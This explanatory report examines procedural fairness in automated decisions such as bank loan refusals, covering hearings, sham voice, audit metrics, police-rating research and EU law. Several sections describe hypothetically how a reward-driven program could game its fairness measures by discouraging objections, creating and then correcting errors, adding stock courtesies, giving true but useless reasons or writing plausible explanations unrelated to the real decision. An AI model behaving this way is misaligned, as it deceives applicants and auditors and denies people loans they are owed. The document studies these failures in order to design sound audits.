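Legal hearings have long served both of the purposes that psychologists discuss. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the history of the principle that decision makers must hear the people affected. The principle's classical defenders thought that hearing everyone made the right answer more likely, whereas modern lawyers usually treat a hearing as each party's right. Either way, a hearing is fair only if the decision maker is open to persuasion.

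A decision-maker can also be too open to persuasion. A judge who always agrees with the latest argument, or with the most eloquent advocate, is a bad judge. If a lending program approved applicants because they wrote well, its hearings would give everyone a voice but favour the educated. In a good hearing, the decision depends on the relevant things people say, not on how they say them. Language models can fail either by ignoring an argument or by giving in to a weak one.

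The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, has built an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties. The system works only from documents, organizing the parties' claims, the evidence and the relevant law, and a human arbitrator stays involved. In the association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, its president, Bridget McCormack, says that the system restates the parties' claims to them and that this can make the process fairer and the result easier to accept.

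An accurate summary of a party's argument would give her some evidence that the system had processed it, and a chance to correct misunderstandings. But a system can summarize an argument well and then give it no weight. McCormack's claim is also a provider's account of its own product, and it doesn't compare how parties react with and without the summaries. Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* reports that qualifying cases should finish about 20% to 25% faster, but describes questions about transparency, fair procedure, bias and the arbitrator's independence as largely unresolved. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, California has moved closer to becoming the first state to bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI.

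The case for AI hearings is strongest where people currently get almost no hearing. In government agencies that decide very large numbers of individual cases, the workload has long put pressure on people's right to a fair process. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could make these agencies' first decisions more accurate, explain refusals more clearly and make appeals easier to bring. To explain a refusal accurately, a language model would need the case record, the criteria and the specific findings against the person. Given only the result, it could still write a plausible explanation, but one that might have nothing to do with the actual decision.

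The same paper warns that officials may trust the system too readily and that one error can affect many cases. A bank would face similar risks if one program handled both refusals and appeals. If a fault in the program caused an applicant's first refusal, the same fault could affect her appeal, even if the bank had invited her to explain herself.

### Whether fair procedures pacify people

If people value being heard so much, an authority could use hearings to win their acceptance of bad results. MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because concern for voice and dignity encourages cooperation but also leaves people open to manipulation and exploitation. He asks whether some of the contentment researchers have measured is "false consciousness", a Marxist term for people's failure to recognize that an arrangement works against their interests.

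Some of the evidence that supporters of fair procedures cite also supports this concern. MacCoun describes research in which criminal defendants with long prison sentences were more satisfied when they considered the process fair and the officials honest. He also reports a study of civil arbitration in US federal courts by Lind, Kulik and colleagues. Litigants' decisions to accept an award were more strongly linked to how fair they considered the procedure (standardized coefficient 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). If these links were entirely causal, making the procedure seem one standard deviation fairer would offset an award more than two standard deviations worse.

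That calculation probably overstates the effect of a hearing, because litigants who were happy with an award may have judged the procedure more kindly. A litigant who has presented her evidence to an impartial arbitrator has good reason to think the award is right, even if it's smaller than she wanted, so her acceptance doesn't show that she was fooled. It is worrying only if the hearing was worse than she believed.

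Sham voice is the clearest example. It differs from an honest hearing after the decision, since the people in an honest late hearing know that they can't change anything:

| | Speaking can change the decision | The speaker thinks it can |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine hearing | Yes | Yes |
| Honest hearing after the decision | No | No |
| Sham voice | No | Yes |
| Genuine hearing that the speaker distrusts | Yes | No |

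Suppose one bank runs the genuine hearings from the earlier example and reverses 5 of its 20 mistaken refusals. A second bank invites applicants to make their case but deletes what they write. If applicants can't tell the difference, both banks could receive the same ratings for voice, even though five people at the second bank go without loans that a genuine hearing would have given them. Avery's finding makes this problem more serious, because the second bank might benefit from its invitation even among applicants who never reply.

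People's suspicion of self-interested motives gives them some protection against insincere fairness. *It's Not Only What You Do, But Why You Do It* reports six studies, including surveys and experiments, of how employees judge their supervisors' motives. Employees considered a supervisor less fair if they thought the supervisor acted fairly out of self-interest, such as a wish for rewards or a good reputation, even after the researchers accounted for how fairly the supervisor actually behaved. The researchers advise organizations not to give supervisors self-interested reasons to be fair. Bonuses for fairness ratings could create such reasons.

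If applicants learned that a bank rewards its program for their ratings, they might react the same way and discount a courteous letter as an attempt to improve the score. This extends the finding from people to software, and applicants may judge a program's purpose differently from a supervisor's. Few applicants will also know how the bank scores its program.

The protection has a second weakness. When employees thought a supervisor wanted to help others, they were more forgiving, especially if the supervisor had treated them unfairly. An organization that seems kind can therefore escape some blame for unfair treatment. If an AI system apologizes warmly for a refusal, some applicants may excuse a poor procedure because they believe someone meant well.

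### Doubts about how much procedures achieve

Esaiasson and colleagues doubt that procedures have this much power. In an abstract reproduced in *New Developments in Procedural Fairness* (2016), they describe many experiments, some with imagined situations and some in the field, on people's willingness to accept decisions by public authorities. The experiments confirmed several relationships that earlier researchers had found, but whether people got the result they wanted had by far the strongest influence on acceptance. The researchers conclude that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance for policies by changing how they decide.

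The second experiment by Hildreth and colleagues fits this conclusion. After learning their results, participants rated the experimenter and the session. Winners gave ratings 0.66 points higher than losers did, while having a voice raised ratings by only about 0.3 points. In the hiring and Mechanical Turk experiments described earlier, people's own results also affected how fair they considered the procedure.

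This helps to explain why the arbitration study seems to favour procedures so strongly. It measured how fair litigants thought the procedure was, and their awards may already have influenced those opinions. Creutzfeldt and Bradford's survey of people who had used UK ombuds services found that getting a favourable result was highly correlated with considering the procedure fair. Experiments change the procedure itself, so they measure only the effect of that change. The settings also differ, since a litigant argues her own case, while someone who dislikes a new tax is one of millions and may never have expected a personal hearing.

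If people react mainly to the outcome, as Esaiasson and colleagues found, authorities can't easily use hearings to pacify people into accepting bad decisions. But a bank also can't expect fair hearings to satisfy many of the people it refuses, so its case for holding them would have to depend less on how applicants react.

Acceptance is only one possible effect. Folger and Konovsky found that procedures mattered most for trust and commitment, which develop over a longer relationship. A refused applicant may not accept the decision but still come back to the bank because it treated her decently.

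### Whether voice and respect are owed

Suppose an applicant earns far too little for the loan she wants, and nothing she could say would change that. The bank invites her to state her case, deletes her reply unread and thanks her for her comments. She never finds out, so she feels well treated. A genuine hearing would have left her with the same decision and the same feelings.

If hearings matter only because they improve decisions, she has lost nothing. A defender of this view can still criticize the bank's general practice, because other applicants will have arguments that should change the result. The bank also can't always know which cases are hopeless, since its records may be wrong. These are strong reasons to read every reply, but they don't apply when the bank is certain and right.

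If hearings matter because they make people feel respected, she has again lost nothing. The bank is harder to condemn on this view, because its deception did make her feel respected.

On a third view, the bank has still wronged the applicant. Folger and Konovsky, drawing on Rawls and Dworkin, argue that fair procedures treat people as ends in themselves and show regard for their dignity. The bank instead had her spend an evening explaining her circumstances so that she would think better of the bank. B was treated similarly when the official tossed a two-headed coin.

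This example doesn't prove that the bank owed her a hearing, because lying to her may be the only thing the bank did wrong. A better test is a case where a bank openly hears no one and gives no reasons, the applicant doesn't mind, and a hearing would have changed nothing. A sceptic can say that nobody has a complaint because nobody is worse off. The reply is that people can have claims that don't depend on being harmed. For example, someone who reads a stranger's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out and nothing comes of it.

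The reply is more persuasive for some procedures than for others. Folger and Konovsky quote Rawls's remark that we show respect by treating people "in ways that they can see to be justified". On this view, a bank with power over something important in a person's life could owe her honest reasons, since without them she can't see whether its decision is justified. A right to speak is harder to derive when the decision follows from a simple rule and undisputed facts. Telling her the rule and letting her correct the facts might then be enough.

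How thorough a hearing people are owed could also depend on what is at stake, since hearings cost money that a bank could otherwise lend. In a survey by MacCoun and Tyler, Americans generally preferred a unanimous twelve-person jury, but favoured quicker methods for minor cases such as shoplifting. Their preferences don't settle what anyone is owed, but they make it less plausible that respect always requires a full hearing.

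If voice is owed to the applicant, the bank has to make a genuine offer to hear her, but she could decline it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) suggests that, in disputes the parties are free to settle, they could decide for themselves whether they have had enough opportunity to present their case. If the only purpose of a hearing were accuracy, the bank would have reason to press for her side whenever it might help, even if she didn't want to give it. Neither her satisfaction nor an equal approval rate would prove that the bank had made a genuine offer.

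## Measuring the process without asking people how they feel

A process measure uses records or observation, instead of people's ratings, to describe how an organization handled a case. For example, a bank's records could show whether it genuinely offered to hear the applicant. They could include when her reply arrived, who opened it and whether the decision changed after she proved that the bank had the wrong address. Process measures would distinguish between the two banks whose eight counts were identical, because only one of them answers the people it refuses. These measures are useful only if a program can't easily score well on them while treating people badly.

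### Four possible measures

The correction rate deals with mistakes in the bank's data. An error is material if the bank would have made the loan with the right data. An auditor can check this by correcting the record against a document, such as a payslip, and running the program again. Then:

correction rate = refusals with a material error that the bank reversed / all refusals with a material error

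A program that approved everyone who objected would have a perfect correction rate, so auditors also need to check that irrelevant corrections, such as fixing a misspelt street name, leave the decision unchanged. The rate also doesn't measure whether the bank's rule is fair. The bar exam model, for example, could have predicted that every Black man would fail even if its records had contained no errors.

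Reason accuracy is the share of refusal letters whose stated reason affected the decision. If a letter says that an applicant's income was €3,000 too low, the auditor adds €3,000 to the applicant's recorded income, changes nothing else and runs the program again. The reason counts as accurate if the program now approves the loan.

Bob's explanation to Alice would pass, although it left out her gender. The auditor should therefore also change features that a letter doesn't mention. A bias spread across several stand-ins for gender would be harder to find, because changing any one of them might not reveal it.

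Time to a human answer is the time from an applicant's request until someone with the power to change the decision responds to her point. Suppose ten people ask, eight get an answer after two days and two never get one. The average wait among people who got an answer is two days, but this leaves out the two who never did, whereas the share of all ten who got an answer within five days, 80%, includes them. Neither figure measures the quality of the answers.

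Outside observers can also code courtesy by reading letters or watching recordings and noting specific acts according to written instructions. *How to measure procedurally (un)just behavior during police-citizen interactions* describes an instrument of this kind, which passed a validity test except for the part that covers neutral decision-making. The researchers also found that officers could act both justly and unjustly in the same encounter. Observers therefore need to score good and bad conduct separately, because a polite greeting could cancel out an insult in a combined score.

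Courtesy is probably the easiest of the four to fake. A program can be set to add stock phrases of thanks with almost no effort, and the resulting letter may charm an observer as well as the applicant.

### Procedural fairness metrics in machine learning

Computer scientists have developed their own process measures, beginning with the information a model uses. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) studied the inputs to systems that predict the risk of crime. According to Popoola and Sheppard, this line of work used the judgments of people recruited online to identify acceptable and unacceptable inputs. Besides rejecting race or gender, people distinguished between features that reflect the causes of criminal behaviour and features that merely correlate with demographic group.

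One simple way to turn such judgments into a score is to count the people who accept every input a model uses. If 35 out of 100 people accept every input to a bank's model, the score is 35%, and the bank can raise it by dropping an input that many people reject.

This score still depends on people's opinions about a rule, but the bank can collect them before it makes any decisions, from people who will never receive one of the program's letters. Changing how applicants feel therefore would not raise the program's score.

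Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that judgments about inputs are subjective and don't capture how a model uses the inputs. Two banks could both use income and debt, for example, while one of them penalizes women more heavily than men for the same debt. The researchers use a metric called GPF, for group procedural fairness, which compares the model's reasons instead. An auditor calculates it as follows:

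1. Pair people from one group with the most similar people from the other.
2. Estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the model's prediction for each person.
3. Test whether these explanations differ between the two groups.

Suppose a man and a woman with almost identical finances both get a loan, and the estimates for their cases are:

| | Effect of income | Effect of debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
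| Man | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Woman | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Their results are the same, so demographic parity and equalized odds would not detect a difference. The explanations differ by 0.2 for income and 0.2 for debt, a total distance of 0.4. If many pairs differed in the same way, the model would be applying different standards to men and women.

The GPF score is a p-value between 0 and 1. It comes from shuffling the explanations between the groups and counting how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones. Wang and colleagues treat a value close to 1 as a sign of a fair process. But p-values also tend to be higher with fewer pairs, so a bank could get a reassuring score by testing too few people.

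The score is also unsuitable for training because it doesn't change smoothly as the model changes, and SHAP, its usual method for estimating the effects of features, is slow. The researchers instead penalized the average distance between paired explanations, which they estimated with a faster method. They tested this on one artificial dataset and six real ones. When the data were unbiased and the model's process was fair by their measure, the results were fair too.

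When the data were biased, training for demographic parity produced a model whose process favoured the disadvantaged group, which offset the bias in the data. People who think fair treatment means judging everyone by the same standard will call this process unfair, while those who think a bank should make up for past discrimination may call it fair. The metric can't settle this disagreement because it is based on the first view.

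Other metrics compare each person's record with an altered copy. Popoola and Sheppard describe EDiff, which Germino and colleagues introduced in 2025. It reverses a protected attribute in the record, such as gender, and adds up the resulting changes in the explanation. A score of zero is ideal. However, if the model doesn't use gender directly, reversing it changes nothing, so a model that discriminated through an applicant's college, like the one in the loan study by Goyal and colleagues, could still score zero.

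In 2026, Popoola and Sheppard added a metric for whether explanations are equally stable in each group when the data change slightly. On reoffending data, the standard SHAP method found no significant difference between groups (p = 0.96), but combining it with LIME, another explanation method, did (p = 0.002). A company that can choose its explanation method can therefore influence whether it passes. These methods also rely only on a model's outputs for submitted cases, so they can't detect a company that gives auditors a different model from the one it uses on customers.

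Even if these metrics were reliable, they would cover only part of procedural fairness, because they mainly measure whether a model treats groups consistently. A bank that refused everyone born on a Tuesday would probably pass, even though the rule is arbitrary. The metrics also don't measure whether applicants can correct a mistake or speak to someone. Popoola and Sheppard add that no existing metric measures whether different groups are equally able to understand and act on the explanations they receive.

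### How a bank can game its correction rate

Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, and 50 of the refusals contain a material error. The bank calculates its correction rate only from the errors that applicants report, because those are easy to count. The table compares what happens when everyone with an error objects with what happens when the bank discourages objections.

| | Everyone objects | Objections discouraged |
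|---|---|---|
| Refusals with a material error | 50 | 50 |
| Errors that applicants contest | 50 | 20 |
| Errors that the bank corrects | 45 | 20 |
| Corrected share of contested errors | 90% | 100% |
| Corrected share of all errors | 90% | 40% |
| Errors that remain | 5 | 30 |

Discouraging objections raises the reported rate from 90% to 100%, although 25 more people go without loans they should have received. If the bank rewards the program for this rate, perceived fairness again affects the score, because people who think a refusal was fair are less likely to contest it. Time to a human answer has the same weakness, since fewer objections mean a shorter queue and faster answers.

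A random audit reveals whether the bank discouraged objections. After the deadline for objections, an outsider draws 200 of the 1,000 refusals and checks each one, whether or not the applicant complained. The sample will contain about ten material errors regardless of how many people objected. The bank will have corrected about nine of them if everyone objected, but only about four if it discouraged objections.

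The results of individual audits will vary by chance. An auditor who raises an alarm after finding three or more uncorrected errors would catch the bank that discourages objections about 96% of the time, and would raise an alarm at the other bank about 6% of the time. With a smaller sample of 50, there is about a 21% chance that the auditor would see none of the 30 errors left uncorrected because the bank discouraged objections.

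The auditor also has to find errors that only the applicant would recognize, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The auditor can ask applicants whether a listed debt is theirs and then check their answers against documents. This question is about facts rather than feelings, although the applicants who reply may differ from those who don't.

If the program were rewarded for the audited rate, it could raise that rate by making 50 extra errors and then correcting them all. The bank would then have corrected 70 errors out of 100, which raises its rate from 40% to 70%, but the original 30 people would still have no loan. Auditors should also report the number of errors that remain, which is harder to improve in this way.

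The audited rate can even reverse the incentive to make refusals seem fair. More objections now lead to more corrections, so a program could score better by making its refusals seem less fair than they are. The bank can weaken this incentive by checking every refusal for errors, so that corrections don't depend on objections. Reason accuracy avoids the problem because it is measured by running the program again, without involving the applicant.

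### Police conduct and citizens' ratings

The most detailed evidence on whether process measures also track perceived fairness comes from policing. *Citizens' Subjective Experience and Police Action* (Worden and McLean, 2017) compares the behavior of police officers in Schenectady, New York, with citizens' ratings of them. Trained observers watched recordings from cameras in police cars and scored just and unjust conduct separately, covering 411 encounters with citizens who had also answered a survey (*Procedural Justice in Police Action*, in the same book).

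The ratings correlated only weakly with observed conduct, at 0.14 for just conduct and −0.31 for unjust conduct. Together, the observers' scores explained at most 12% of the variation in the ratings. Treating people badly therefore seems to lower officers' ratings more than treating people well raises them.

In most mismatches, citizens rated the conduct higher than observers did. Half of the citizens gave very high ratings when observers recorded little fair conduct, and nearly two thirds did when observers recorded a moderate amount. Only 7% of all cases combined good conduct with a low or moderate rating.

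Two cases show that observers' records and survey answers can differ widely. Officers arrested a woman after a fight with her former partner. They explained the law to her, avoided arresting her in front of her children and let her change her clothes. The observers recorded a lot of just conduct and nothing unjust, but her survey answers were very negative. In another case, an officer shouted at a man in the street and handcuffed him before telling him why. The observers recorded more unjust than just conduct, yet he gave the police high ratings. He had been drinking, and he answered the survey a few weeks later.

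The comparison doesn't prove that the citizens were wrong. Observers can miss things that matter to the person in front of the officer, and errors in both measures weaken any correlation between them. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities roughly corrects for these errors. If each measure had a reliability of 0.7, the correlations would be about 0.20 and −0.44, still modest. Worden and McLean tentatively attribute the generosity mainly to citizens' existing attitudes towards the police.

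Ratings can also mislead about which conduct works. Officers who explained their decisions more received lower ratings when their other conduct was the same. Worden and McLean suspect that officers explain themselves most in situations that people dislike anyway, such as arrests. A bank that wrote its fullest explanations for the refusals that upset applicants most could see the same pattern and wrongly conclude that explanations annoy people.

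Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning the treatment at random. In an Australian trial at roadside breath tests, drivers gave higher ratings after officers followed a script based on procedural fairness. But only about 13% of drivers returned the survey, and later trials that copied the design did not get the same results.

Some police departments have nevertheless tried managing by citizens' ratings. McLean and Worden (2016), in *Measuring, Managing, and Enhancing Procedural Justice in Policing*, studied two departments whose commanders received these ratings every month. Because ratings are only loosely related to officers' conduct, a commander who saw them rise would have little reason to conclude that officers were behaving better. McCluskey et al., in a study of police body cameras, suggest monitoring conduct directly, including officers' discourtesy.

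In the Schenectady study, people whom the police had arrested gave lower ratings than others did, and their ratings followed police conduct more closely. The share of them who gave very high ratings ranged from 23% when observers recorded little just conduct to 58% when they recorded the most. Refused loan applicants may resemble this group more than the others, so a bank that surveys its customers might learn more from those it refused, though the comparison between arrests and loans is loose.

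### Duties already in European law

European law already requires some of what these measures record. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. When an organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

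A bank could get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve every refusal without reading it. Records could expose this. If an employee spends ten seconds on each of 1,000 refusals and changes none, the human involvement is probably nominal.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The amendments that became law in July 2026 concern the AI Act, so they don't alter these rights.

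In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on explanations of automated decisions in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that the case concerned both the GDPR's right of access to personal data and its rules on automated decisions.

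The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes the ruling. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, and can challenge the decision. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but telling her how much different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. If a company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

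Bob's explanation to Alice would pass the test for reason accuracy, but it would be hard to defend as an account of how he used her data.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to have the organization using an AI system explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organizations, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and affect the person adversely. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment and access to essential services such as credit.

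The starting date of the right in Article 86 is not entirely clear. The 2026 amendments kept 2 August 2026 as the date from which the AI Act generally applies, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses that they postpone only particular duties. The amended *Article 113* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading people already have the right.

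However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists 2 December 2027 as the date these rules begin to apply to Annex III systems. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so Article 86 would not yet cover anything. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a refused applicant has a stronger case under the GDPR.

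None of these laws requires a bank to be courteous, and a bank can explain a bad rule as clearly as a good one. But the laws do give each applicant an individual claim, which an average score across all applicants does not.

### Rewards, constraints and audits

A bank could include process measures in the program's reward. The program would then keep improving on them as long as doing so raised its reward, and it might correct errors in cheap ways that nobody had thought of. The designer could also decide how much weight to give accurate reasons relative to earnings.

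If correcting an error loses the program 0.3 points and gains it 0.2, the program will leave the error alone, even if the correction would help the applicant. A reward also encourages the program to exploit any weakness in the measure, for example by discouraging objections, making deliberate errors or adding stock courtesies. The accuracy of the program's reasons is the most suitable measure to reward because a computer can check it and applicants' feelings don't affect it. Even so, a program could give every rejected applicant the true but useless reason that they would have got the loan with ten times their income.

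Fixed constraints rule out such trades. The bank could block any refusal letter whose stated reason fails the test, and delay the final refusal until an employee has answered the applicant's objection. The bank would have to give every applicant the same minimum, however burdensome that was in her case. Constraints therefore suit the view that a bank owes each person honest reasons, and they resemble the legal duties.

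A constraint does not push a program to do better than the minimum it sets. The program can also select misleading letters that the test wrongly passes, if those letters earn more. A poorly chosen constraint can be worse than none. For example, a rule that no more than 1% of refusals may contain a known error would give the bank a reason not to look for errors.

The remaining option is to leave the measures out of the program's objective and have outside auditors check a random sample of cases. Independent researchers would also survey applicants about fairness. The bank would keep both sets of results out of training, so the program couldn't learn to score well on either. The auditors could use methods too slow for training, such as phoning applicants and checking documents.

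Surveys would add information that records lack, because people may object to something nobody thought to measure. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) presents a survey for students in Bangladesh that asks how they become aware of unfairness and what explanations and control they expect. Answers to such questions could suggest new process measures.

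Audits usually find problems after someone has been hurt, and they protect nobody if the bank ignores the findings. If managers use survey ratings to decide which programs to keep, they can end up favouring persuasive programs, just as they can when they use complaints. Suppose a bank tests ten versions of a program and keeps the one with the highest rating. On average, that rating will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If all ten versions treat people equally well, the advantage can only come from luck or persuasion.

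The bank could reduce this risk by using a survey only to start an investigation. If ratings fell, auditors would examine the records, and the bank would change the program only if they found a fault in how it handled cases. But a real grievance might then go without a remedy until someone found a way to measure it. The survey would also miss many problems if applicants were as generous as the citizens of Schenectady, so the random audits would have to continue when ratings were high.

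A bank could combine the designs by imposing accurate reasons and a human answer as constraints and leaving outside auditors to assess correction rates and courtesy. The auditors could also check the constraints by comparing what an applicant wrote with the answer she received. They would need to read both to notice a reply that met a rule about speed but ignored her point.
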